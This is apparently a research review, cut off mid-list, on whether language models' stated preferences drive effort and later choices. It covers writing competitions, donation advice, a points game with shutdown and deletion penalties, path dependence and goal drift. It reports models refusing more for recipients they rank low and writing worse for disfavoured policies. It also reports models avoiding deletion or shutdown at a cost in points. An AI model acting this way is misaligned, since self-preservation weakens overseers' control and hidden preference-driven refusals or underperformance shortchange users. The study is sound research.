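A model that suspects it is being tested might say or do what it thinks the researchers want to see. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results, but consider it a smaller problem than in most evaluations because the model had to do the work whether or not it suspected a test, and most of the choices had no obvious right answer. Their results support this view, since a model trying to look helpful would be unlikely to avoid tedious work or questions that call for an uncomfortable truth. The argument is weaker for moral dilemmas, where the approved answer is often obvious and a neutral reply may be safest. Gu and colleagues suspect that Claude was neutral because it was trained to avoid committing itself.

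A model's answers and actions may also differ because it has no stable preference behind either. The high rates of neutral answers suggest this, as do the costs that shifted when Yamin and colleagues repeated a model's own probability back to it. But instability alone doesn't easily explain the rest of the evidence. Fitted weights predicted four in five new choices in Freedman and Toni's study, and fitted utilities predicted more than nine in ten in Zhou and Ackerman's, though in both cases the new choices came in the same format as the old ones. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that models have fairly stable preferences within one kind of prompt, and that strong preferences carry over to another kind but weak ones often don't.

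Wang and colleagues could test this with a small addition to their experiments. They could show the same models the same pairs of tasks, in both orders and in fresh contexts, and ask which task the model would choose without having it do either. Asking twice would show how much the answers vary when the question stays the same. If a model then picked A over C in 73% of its answers but started on A in only 50% of runs, neither noise nor the order of the options could explain the difference.

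## Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

A preference can rank options, so that a model names A when asked to choose between A and C. It can also motivate the model to work harder or better when getting A depends on its work. The experiments in which models had to start on the task they picked tested only slightly more than ranking, because a model got the task it wanted just by naming it.

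People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. A language model might not, because ranking outcomes and doing a task depend on different things. To rank saving 60 people above saving one jellyfish, a model needs only information about how people value such outcomes, which is plentiful in its training text. When it writes an essay, a promised outcome is one sentence in the context, and that sentence affects the essay's quality only if training has made quality depend on sentences like it. Companies train chatbots to answer well regardless of the stakes, so there is no obvious reason why training would create that dependence.

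Let p(e) be an agent's chance of success if it makes effort e, c(e) the cost of that effort to the agent, and v the amount by which it values the promised outcome above nothing happening. An agent that cares about the outcome chooses the effort that maximises

p(e) × v − c(e)

If effort lowers the agent's utility, a larger v justifies more of it. If it doesn't, the agent works as hard as it can for any positive v, and increasing v changes nothing. If v is negative, the agent does best by failing. Fitted utilities can't be used to find v because they measure only the differences between outcomes. An outcome near the bottom of a model's ranking could be something it would mildly like or something it would rather prevent.

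### The same essay for a different prize

In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes that models rank highly also motivate them. The outcomes were political policies and saving lives from a particular religion, nationality or animal species. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models in each of these four areas. These rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. In the animal ranking, for instance, GPT-5.4 mini put saving 60 humans at the top and saving one king cobra at the bottom.

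Each model then entered a series of writing competitions, for which it wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, postmortems on technical failures and translations from Chinese into English. Zhou and Ackerman told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They gave the model the same assignment twice and changed only the outcome, which came once from the top third of the model's own ranking and once from the bottom third.

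The experiment used 75 pairs of outcomes for every combination of model, task and area, which gives 8,400 pairs of texts. Three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, judged which text in each pair was better or declared a tie, and the majority verdict counted. The judges saw each pair in both orders and were not told what the sponsor had promised.

Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for it. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that writing quality could change and that the judges would notice.

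| Difference between the prompts | Essays | Abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | All tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Appeal for effort, against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
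| Harmful outcome, against none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

Each figure is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, won by the text from the first prompt named in the row. Even at the top of its interval, the win rate for the preferred outcome is only 3.6 points above 50%, less than a seventh of the gain from the appeal for effort. The judges called ties in 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs in the first row. If each tie counted as half a win, the 51.2% in that row would fall to roughly 50.6%.

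A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably raise the win rate either. The models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated prize. Letting them reason before they wrote their essays did not help.

One possible exception is the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, where the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to *do llms have desires*, an online post about the study, this came entirely from the political policies and seemed to reflect worse writing for policies the models ranked low, such as a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. In the terms above, v may have been negative for these policies. This is one result out of ten, explained after the fact, but these are the pairs where one would expect a preference to show first.

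### What the controls establish

The appeal for effort improved the postmortems in 25 of the 28 combinations. They grew by 66 words on average and included more concrete plans for preventing a repeat, whereas replacing a dispreferred outcome with a preferred one added fewer than two words. The improvement rules out one explanation of the null result, that the models cared about the outcomes but were already writing as well as they could because effort had no downside for them.

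The appeal does not show that the models can be motivated, though, because it was an instruction to produce the strongest text they could, and they followed it. The essays also improved when the prompt described the model as a world-class essayist, even though that description gave it nothing to gain. The models probably matched their writing to the kind of text the prompt called for, and a sentence about a sponsor's plans doesn't call for any particular kind of essay.

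Only the harmful outcomes, which included research into biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, show that a promised consequence can affect the quality of a model's writing. After Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the remaining texts were still shorter and worse than those written with no promised consequence. The models may have held back to stop the research. Alternatively, training to refuse such requests may have made them write more cautiously even when they complied, whether or not they had any view about the research going ahead.

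Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry when they added a sentence or two before a task in tests of five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model that the task was meaningless, or too hard to be worth trying, reliably reduced the effort and overall quality of its answer, as rated by a judging model. Promises of $1,000, encouragement and similar prefixes helped some models but not others, though threatening a loss of money generally had more effect than promising a gain. The discouraging prefixes come close to telling the model not to try, so they too may work as instructions.

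Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, partly because models did better on tasks for which they had reported more motivation. The average correlation between the report before the task and the quality of the work was 0.33. But this compares different tasks. A model asked to count to a billion reports little motivation and also cannot finish. Its report may just be a forecast of how well it will do, as *do llms have desires* points out. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the prize.

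### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences affect a wider range of behavior. They used five unnamed frontier models from two unnamed companies. They first asked the models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and say which had the more positive impact on the world. They then gave the models other requests in separate contexts.

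The models' donation advice closely followed their rankings. When a user said he had won $1,000 and asked which of two recipients to give it to, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the first ranking. When he asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. But both requests are almost the same question as the original one. Someone who thinks a charity does more good will normally recommend it, and the second prompt told the models to give more to the more useful recipients. The advice would matter to a user, but it shows only that the ranking is stable across wordings, which is still the first of the two roles.

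The refusals are more informative. Slama and colleagues repeated the $1,000 question without the opening line they had used to get the models to answer, and resubmitted each query up to 100 times until the model named a recipient. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. The reasons they gave also differed, with three of the models calling the choice personal in 51–61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients and 96–99% of those involving the highest-ranked quarter. A user would have no way of knowing that the model's ranking affected how readily it helped. Motivation may not explain the link, since recipients that a model ranks low may also be more controversial, and training could make it cautious about them for that reason.

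To test performance, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third tended to be less accurate for recipients it ranked higher, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of two sets of questions. Two others showed no clear relationship. The correlations measure how steadily accuracy rose with rank, not how much, and even the steady increases were tiny. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

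Slama and colleagues also ran the models as agents, with a command line, Python and web search, on 53 research questions from the benchmark GAIA and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Success would again bring a donation to one of the model's five favourite or five least favourite recipients. No model did significantly better for its favourites. This experiment comes closer to a long task than any other in these studies, but it could have missed a modest effect. Each model made 400 hacking attempts for its favourite recipients and 400 for its least favourite. If it solved 80% of the challenges and the attempts were independent, the experiment would reliably detect only gaps of about eight percentage points or more. The challenges were also ones that models usually solve, which left less room for extra effort to improve the results.

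They suggest two reasons for the weak effects. Training to be helpful may outweigh the preferences whenever a user needs something done, or the preferences may be associations learned from text that don't reflect any goal. The writing competitions are some evidence against the first reason, because the models there were not doing their best despite this training, and a preferred outcome still did not lead them to do better.

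### Giving up points in a game

A preference can also show in what an agent gives up. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3, and told them that they would receive that many points and that their goal was to maximise points. Depending on the version, a model that chose 3 would also lose computing power, lose some capabilities, be shut down for a time, come under human oversight or risk having its weights deleted. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time. The penalty or reward ranged in size from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

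They fitted a curve to the choices,

log[P(3)/(1 − P(3))] = β_0 + β_1 r

where r is the level of the cost. The model picks 3 half the time when r = −β_0/β_1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the loss of capabilities, β_1 was −0.72 and the switch came at 5.15. On this curve, the model takes the third point about 91% of the time at level 2 and 11% of the time at level 8.

Such smooth trade-offs were rare. Of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, Mikaelson and colleagues class one as a gradual trade-off, four as a switch at a threshold, 17 as weak and 26 as no trade-off at all. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the third point if there was any chance of deletion but showed no trade-off for the other penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a chance of deletion until it reached about 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro never changed its choice. The one gradual trade-off is hard to interpret, because the prompt was about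 losing capabilities but described the scale in terms of time spent shut down.

Mikaelson and colleagues take the 26 flat results as a sign that the models lack a coherent set of preferences. Many of these results may have a simpler explanation, because the prompt told the model to maximise points and a model that always picks 3 is following that instruction. The game therefore tests whether a preference is strong enough to override an instruction. This is a harder test than the writing competitions, where working harder also served the stated goal.

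A model might avoid shutdown only to keep scoring points. To check, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-5's reluctance to lose capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they took as a sign that it had been protecting future points. But they collected only ten answers per level instead of 50, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

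The outcomes were also imaginary, because Mikaelson and colleagues could not delete a company's model or give it free time. Wang and colleagues count the study as one of stated preferences.

### How far the null result reaches

The writing competitions have the same weakness. A model could reasonably doubt that a sponsor would save 60 giraffes because of a well-written postmortem, and an agent that doubts the prize has little reason to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman reply in *do llms have desires* that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing, and that the models' reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. This is only partly convincing. Harmful wording may trigger caution by itself and so lower quality even when the model considers the scenario fictional, whereas an imaginary benefit gives no comparable reason to try harder. Most of the competitions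 also ran with reasoning switched off, so they produced no reasoning to check for suspicion.

A smaller worry is that the judges might have missed some improvements, such as fewer factual errors, because they tended to prefer longer texts with rarer words, the kind the appeal for effort produced. To guard against this, Zhou and Ackerman measured 59 features of the texts. The appeal moved 88.1% of them in the direction the judges preferred, while the preferred outcome moved 52.5%, about what would be expected by chance.

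Whether a model can try harder depends on the task. An emphatic request for effort did not improve scores on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. Zhou and Ackerman found no benefit from preferred outcomes on such benchmarks either, but this is weak evidence that preferred outcomes don't increase effort, because nothing else they tried had raised the scores. The lack of benefit on the four writing tasks is stronger evidence, because there was room to improve.

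It also concerns preferences about world events, such as lives saved in distant countries, which have no connection with anything the model does next. Wang and colleagues found preferences about the model's own work, for interesting questions and against tedious lists, but nobody has offered a model the work it prefers as a reward. The seven models did not include the most capable ones available in June 2026, and all had been through chat training. The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that promising a model a world event it ranks highly does not make it write noticeably better. Still, this is enough to show that a model with a coherent ranking of outcomes will not necessarily pursue the ones it ranks highly.

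### What a test in a long task would need

A model writing a single essay has few chances to vary its effort, but an agent fixing a program can run one more test, read another file, try again after a failure or stop. Small differences in effort at each step could add up, and software can count them without a judge. The main score could be the number of hidden tests the program passes, while the number of attempts and checks would record effort.

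The prize should be something the researchers can deliver. They could promise that the next task will be one of the model's favourite kinds of question if it succeeds, or a list to alphabetise if it fails or stops early, and then keep the promise. They could also make real donations and let the agent look up the records of earlier ones. They would need to measure the model's ranking of these prizes beforehand, in separate contexts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, report that what models say about themselves can predict their behaviour within the same conversation, but often doesn't predict it in a separate one. The ranking should include "nothing happens" as an option, to show which prizes the model would want and which it would avoid.

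The same tasks should be run with a prize the agent ranks high, with one it ranks low and with no prize. Another set of runs should simply ask the agent to try hard. If that request does not raise the score, the task leaves no room for extra effort to improve it, and a null result for the prizes would be uninformative. The instructions should also let the agent stop when it judges the work good enough, because telling it to do its best would hide any effect of the prize.

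With a success rate near 50%, such a test would need roughly 1,600 independent runs for each prize to detect a difference of five percentage points, though comparing results task by task would reduce that number. The software would also have to keep the promise in the agent's context throughout. Otherwise, an agent that no longer had access to the promise would look the same as one whose effort did not depend on the prize.

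## How an agent's earlier choices change its later ones

In most of the experiments so far, a model made one choice in a fresh context. An agent partway through a long task also has a record of its earlier actions, which can change what it does next. This change is sometimes reasonable, as with the buyer who received faulty parts, and sometimes an error.

### The same-state test

To find out whether an agent is path-dependent, a researcher brings it to the same state by two histories, h and h′, and keeps all the relevant information equal. She then compares how often it picks an option x:

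Δ = P(x | h) − P(x | h′)

Suppose an agent building a website must choose between two charting libraries, X and Y, for a new page. In half the runs it used X on an earlier page, and in the other half it used Y. The earlier page works in both cases, the new page shares no code with it, and the user has said that the pages don't need to match. If the agent picks X 80% of the time after using X and 50% of the time after using Y, then Δ, the difference between those rates, is 0.3. For a path-independent agent, Δ would be zero. With 100 runs per history, the 95% interval around 0.3 is about 0.17 to 0.43. With ten runs per history, it would include zero.

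This test is in one respect easier to run on a language model than on people. People who chose X before may like X more than other people do, so their later choices would differ even if the earlier choice had no effect. A language model's weights are the same in every run, and only the context and any saved files carry over from one step to the next, so a researcher can write both histories and assign them at random.

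Keeping the information equal is harder. If the earlier page loaded quickly, the record is evidence that X is fast, and if the user saw the page and didn't complain, it is also evidence that the user is happy with X. In most published experiments, the models being compared have seen different results, arguments or purchases, or one of them has seen none. Any difference in their choices may therefore be partly or entirely due to learning.

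It can be desirable for an agent to change its choices in response to earlier results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept each of a series of contracts and could see their earlier successes and failures. Half of their earlier attempts had failed. By the ninth contract, many of the larger models were accepting contracts far less often than at the start, and the profits of GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models rose greatly. The models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, so they had adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

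A model's choices can also depend on the form in which it receives information. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that conversational models chose quite differently when a prompt stated a gamble's odds than when it showed a history of the gamble's outcomes. Replacing an agent's record with a summary may therefore change the agent's choices, even if the summary leaves out nothing important.

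### Why a record might change a choice

An agent may repeat its earlier choices because the model is continuing a pattern. Language models learn to predict text, and in a text where an agent has picked X five times, the most likely next choice is often X. If this is the cause, the tendency should grow with the number of repetitions and should persist even when another agent made the earlier choices.

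An agent may also treat past actions as evidence of what the user wants, since the user could have objected to them. This inference is often sound. The effect should disappear if the record shows that a coin toss decided the earlier choices and that the user doesn't mind which option the agent picks.

Anchoring is a pull towards a number the model has recently seen, such as its own last bid. If anchoring is why the last bid affects the next one, an irrelevant number in the same place should have a similar effect.

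Finally, an agent may continue a task because of money or effort it has already spent. *CogBias* (2026) defines the sunk-cost error as continuing irrationally because of resources that one cannot recover. An agent that makes this error should be more willing to continue the more it has spent, even when the money or effort still needed and the expected benefit stay the same. An agent that has written 900 lines of a 1,000-line program usually has a good reason to finish it, because only 100 lines remain. A test for the error therefore has to hold the remaining work constant.

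*History Anchors* (2026) reports that several models moved towards harmful choices when given both a record of harmful past actions and an instruction to stay consistent.

### Orders that depend on the previous phase

It is easiest to identify an error when the history contains nothing useful. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a standard problem in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Each unit sells for 12 francs and costs either 3 or 9, unsold units are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. With price p and cost c, the best order q* satisfies

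P(demand ≤ q*) = (p − c)/p

This gives 225 units when the margin is high and 75 when it is low. The prompt states the price, the cost and the range of demand, so the model has no reason to change its order based on earlier rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all old by the time the study appeared in December 2025. They gave the models feedback after every round and ran each condition ten times with different sequences of demand. Some runs began with the high-margin phase and others with the low-margin phase.

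The paper's main evidence that the starting phase affects later choices is that GPT-4 kept adjusting in the same way after the margin changed. It moved its order towards the previous round's demand in 77.5% of early adjustments in the high-margin phase and 80.0% in the low-margin phase that followed. But a model that always adjusts towards the latest demand would show the same pattern even if the first phase had no effect on it.

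The size of the orders is more informative. Liu and colleagues report how far the average order moved from the middle of the range towards the best order. In units, their scores come to approximately:

| | High margin, first phase | High margin, after low | Low margin, first phase | Low margin, after high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 181 | 184 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 180 | 172 | 158 | 179 |
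| Llama 8B | 148 | 150 | 160 | 157 |
| Best order | 225 | 225 | 75 | 75 |

If earlier orders act as an anchor, orders should be higher after a high-margin phase and lower after a low-margin one. GPT-4o's orders followed this pattern in both phases, and it barely changed its order when the margin fell from high to low. GPT-4's orders followed it only in the low-margin phase, and the Llama model's didn't follow it in either. Liu and colleagues give no significance test for these differences, so they are suggestive evidence of anchoring in one older model.

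Recent demand had a much clearer effect on GPT-4o's orders. In the runs that began with a low margin, it moved its order towards the latest demand after every one of its largest misses, whereas people in an earlier experiment left theirs unchanged about 72% of the time. Moving the order this way is an error, because one round's demand doesn't help predict the next. The error can be partly corrected. When the prompt included the formula for the best order and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best.

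### Money already spent

In a classic experiment on escalating commitment, people put more money into a failing division if they had originally chosen to fund it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played an executive dividing $20 million between two divisions, one of which had received $10 million five years earlier. The model had made that first decision itself in half of the 2,000 trials, and a predecessor had made it in the other half.

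When the funded division had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. When the division had done well, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, respectively. Past performance had a large effect, which is reasonable because five years of results are evidence about the future. Responsibility for the earlier choice had a small effect, and for a failing division it was the opposite of the effect in people, who give more if they chose the division themselves.

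This is close to a same-state test, because the financial history is similar and the main difference is who made the first decision. However, the model was told that its job depended on good judgement only in the prompts about its own decision. The predecessor's choice of division was also random, while the model picked its own, so the two sets of trials may have contained different mixes of divisions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a tighter comparison, in which the past decision and the evidence against it stay the same and only the decision-maker changes.

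Barkett and colleagues also had o4-mini advise a vice-president on his plans. In 500 trials, it never endorsed putting more money into a failing division. But it endorsed putting more into a recovering division only 5.6% of the time, so it may have been advising against reinvestment in general, not just reinvestment motivated by sunk costs.

Barkett and colleagues report what they call escalation in two further experiments. In one, two agents who discussed the decision as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one agent decided and the other advised. In the other, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was facing a divorce and a child's tuition fees. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average.

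Neither experiment isolates the effect of past spending. The first varies how the agents discuss the decision. In the second, the executive stands to gain from supporting the division regardless of earlier choices, so a model playing the part well could support it for that reason alone. A test of sunk cost would keep the stock options and vary only the past support. *CogBias* also cites work from 2024 in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The restraint o4-mini showed when deciding alone may therefore not extend to other models and wordings.

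### Staying close to past experiments

An agent's history can be useful and still distort its choices. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned experiments on seven datasets. In each round, the model picked a batch of candidates, such as combinations of solvent, ligand and temperature, and then saw their measured results. A good search usually mixes candidates that resemble the best so far with others about which little is known.

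The models mostly chose candidates that differed in only a few components from those already in the context, and reasoning strengthened this tendency, even though 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring. Among the reasoning models without tools, a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel or rarer choices, and an explicit instruction to explore made no difference either. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were trying to explore but were bad at finding unfamiliar candidates.

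To test whether the record of past results was responsible, the researchers compared two versions of an agent. Both had a statistical tool that learned from all the past results, but only one also had those results in its context. The version without them in its context chose uncertain candidates about as readily as Thompson sampling, a standard search method that balances exploration against known rewards. Its choices also more closely matched its stated intention to explore.

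Both versions had access to the same results in some form, so this comparison is more informative than one that deletes the agent's history. But the agent without the record had to rely more on the tool, whose recommendations can already take uncertainty into account. Some of the extra exploration may therefore have come from the tool.

Removing the record changed how the agent searched, but the effect on performance was mixed. Staying close to past candidates can help when the best candidates resemble other good ones, and hurt when they don't. Akke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 that fits this explanation, but with only seven datasets the 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.96. The models did not do what they said they were trying to do, but it isn't clear that this made their results worse.

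Akke and colleagues also tested whether the models gave new results too much weight, using a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rational agent cannot predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs, so on average its beliefs should move only as much as its uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no belief held with probability p, movement is the squared change in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). An agent that goes from 50% to 80% has a movement of 0.09, and its uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If it then goes back to 50%, its total movement is 0.18, but its uncertainty is back at 0.25.

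On measures of this kind, all five models overreacted to new results. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. A separate model inferred many of these beliefs from the reasoning traces, but beliefs derived from the choices showed a similar pattern. New data should change an agent's choices, so the error is in the size of the change.

### Examples that set a mood

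Earlier material can also influence a choice when it contains no results or decisions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had twelve models choose between standard and premium versions of ordinary products. A cue presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or as a practical errand. In one experiment, the models saw eight examples with cues, then a question without a cue about a different product.

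Seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families chose the premium product 49% of the time on average with eight practical examples and 74% of the time with eight examples about pleasure, a Δ of 0.25. In Bradley-Terry terms, moving a single choice from 49% to 74% takes a utility shift of about 1.1, slightly more than the gap between tasks A and C in the three-task example. Sun and colleagues left the choices out of the examples, so the models could not have been copying a run of earlier answers, but this also means the experiment doesn't show how a model's own purchases would affect its later purchases.

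It is unclear whether this effect is an error. A shop assistant who had watched a customer buy eight treats might reasonably suggest the nicer jam. But the cues were about other products, and an agent that picks a nicer product because earlier purchases were treats would badly serve a user who needs a cheap replacement.

More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to a cue in the question itself. The two largest Qwen models reacted less than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model reacted about three times as much as the smallest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted more on average than the largest Qwen model. Reasoning did not reduce the effect in the four Qwen models, and increased it in two of them.

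Sun and colleagues found that cues influenced a model's choices less when it already had a strong preference. A fixed shift in utility would change a choice probability less near 0% or 100% than near 50%, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the shift in the logits also shrank. An agent's history is therefore most likely to matter when the options are close in value.

### Opinions that change as the context grows

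Long conversations and documents can change a model's answers to questions about values. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after giving them something to discuss or read. After a debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%.

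They also measured actions, using tasks in which a model's choice of tool implied a position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their answers early in a conversation, but their actions kept changing as it went on. An agent may therefore keep changing how it acts after its stated views have settled.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because sampling alone can change an answer. Geng and colleagues do not report how often the models changed their answers when nothing happened between the two questions. Two models had also initially disagreed on some of the safety questions. Answers to such questions are more likely to vary from run to run, which makes later changes more likely.

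A comparison within their own data helps to fill the gap. In another experiment, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading long texts or doing online research, which usually left only short excerpts in the context. The share of positions that changed was:

| | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
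| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so randomness probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Grok 4's answers also changed much more after reading than after research. Geng and colleagues report that reading consistently moved answers towards the politics of the text, which random changes would not do. The changes in actions are harder to interpret because they were nearly as common after short excerpts as after whole books, as would be expected if many were random.

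Facts in the texts could justify a change of mind. To test whether such facts explained the changes, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, both before any sentences were removed and after 200 were. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. That may be right, but texts of up to 80,000 words could still have contained plenty of relevant argument after the cuts.

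Changing an answer after hearing a good argument can be reasonable. Researchers could separate persuasion from path dependence by giving a model the same arguments for and against a position in both orders. The model would have the same information at the end of each conversation, so any difference in its final answers would be due to the order.

### Whether a model carries out its own plan

An agent's plan is part of its history, and it is supposed to affect the agent's later choices. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes McClennen's description of dynamic consistency as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". A resolute chooser achieves this by choosing based on its plan as well as its remaining options, as an example in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows. Its path dependence is therefore not necessarily a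 mistake.

According to *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017), Johnson and Busemeyer found in 2001 that people usually change their planned choices as they move through a decision tree, and do so more in longer trees. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model.

A 2025 audit by Puutio and Do tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek in 1,600 completions and reported violations of "sequential rationality" in 32% of cases. A violation here means cooperating in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Such cooperation is irrational only if the model's sole aim is to maximize its own payoff, and the measure doesn't compare a choice with an earlier plan.

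The same audit found time inconsistency in 34% of cases. A typical example is preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent with these preferences would plan to wait for the larger sum and then change its mind when the smaller one became available. But a reversal between two questions only suggests that the agent would abandon such a plan, because an agent that could see the plan in its context might keep to it.

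The standard money pump would be a good test of whether a model's plan affects its later choices. A researcher could ask the model at the start what it would do at each of the three offers, then make the offers one at a time, keeping the plan in the context in only some of the runs. Plans and actions would sometimes agree by chance, so only agreement above chance would show that the plan had an effect.

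Some departures from the plan would be noise. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked how an agent's preferred move changed while it reasoned about a single step. Even after the probability of a move had passed 90%, there was an 8.9% chance that the agent's preference would switch at least once before it acted. Other departures would be sensible, so the researcher should include runs in which an offer is better than the model expected when it planned. A model that refuses the better offer because it had planned to refuse gives its history too much weight.

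## Keeping to a goal over a long task

An agent on a long task has to keep to its user's goal across hundreds of choices. It may follow the goal less closely as the record of the run grows. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift, which they define as an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal over time.

### What counts as drift

Suppose an agent manages a portfolio, with instructions to keep emissions low, and in its fortieth quarter it buys shares in an oil company. It may have drifted, but there are other explanations:

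- It lacks skill. It misread the emissions data, and would have made the same mistake in its first quarter.
- It had a good reason to change its plan. The client has since written to say that returns now come first.
- The instruction was ambiguous. "Keep emissions low" might allow one oil company among many wind farms.

A researcher can rule out some of these by giving the agent the same goal and the same decision in a fresh context:

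D = P(off-goal action | goal, long history) − P(off-goal action | goal, no history)

An agent that misreads the data and buys the oil stock 10% of the time, both in a fresh context and after 40 quarters, has a D of zero. If the rate after 40 quarters is 35%, D is 0.25. Poor skill and unclear instructions mostly cancel out because they affect the fresh context too. A letter from the client doesn't cancel out because it appears only in the history, so the researcher also has to check that nothing in the history justifies the change. Even after that check, an agent that reads long contexts badly would appear to drift.

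Outside a controlled experiment, it is harder to tell drift from an appropriate change of priorities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes one agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives, as its commander would want, and another that optimises for a misreading of the commander's intent. It concludes that testers have no accepted criterion for telling such cases apart. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, which also makes it hard to catch as it happens.

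An assigned goal comes from the prompt, whereas a model's own preference would show in what it does when the prompt assigns no goal. An agent can drift from its assigned goal without preferring another, for instance by continuing a pattern in its context. To test whether a preference is involved, a researcher can assign goal X and pressure the agent towards goal Y, then swap the two. If the agent leaves X for Y much more readily than it leaves Y for X, under equally strong pressure, that suggests it prefers Y.

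### A simulated fund manager

Arike and colleagues put an agent in charge of a stock portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget, news and a list of stocks, and uses tools to buy and sell. Some of the stocks serve low emissions and the others serve high profits, so the agent cannot pursue both goals with the same money. The experiments combine four elements:

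1. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, assigns a goal, such as minimising the portfolio's emissions. In a baseline run, the agent starts with this goal, no holdings and no pressure to abandon it.
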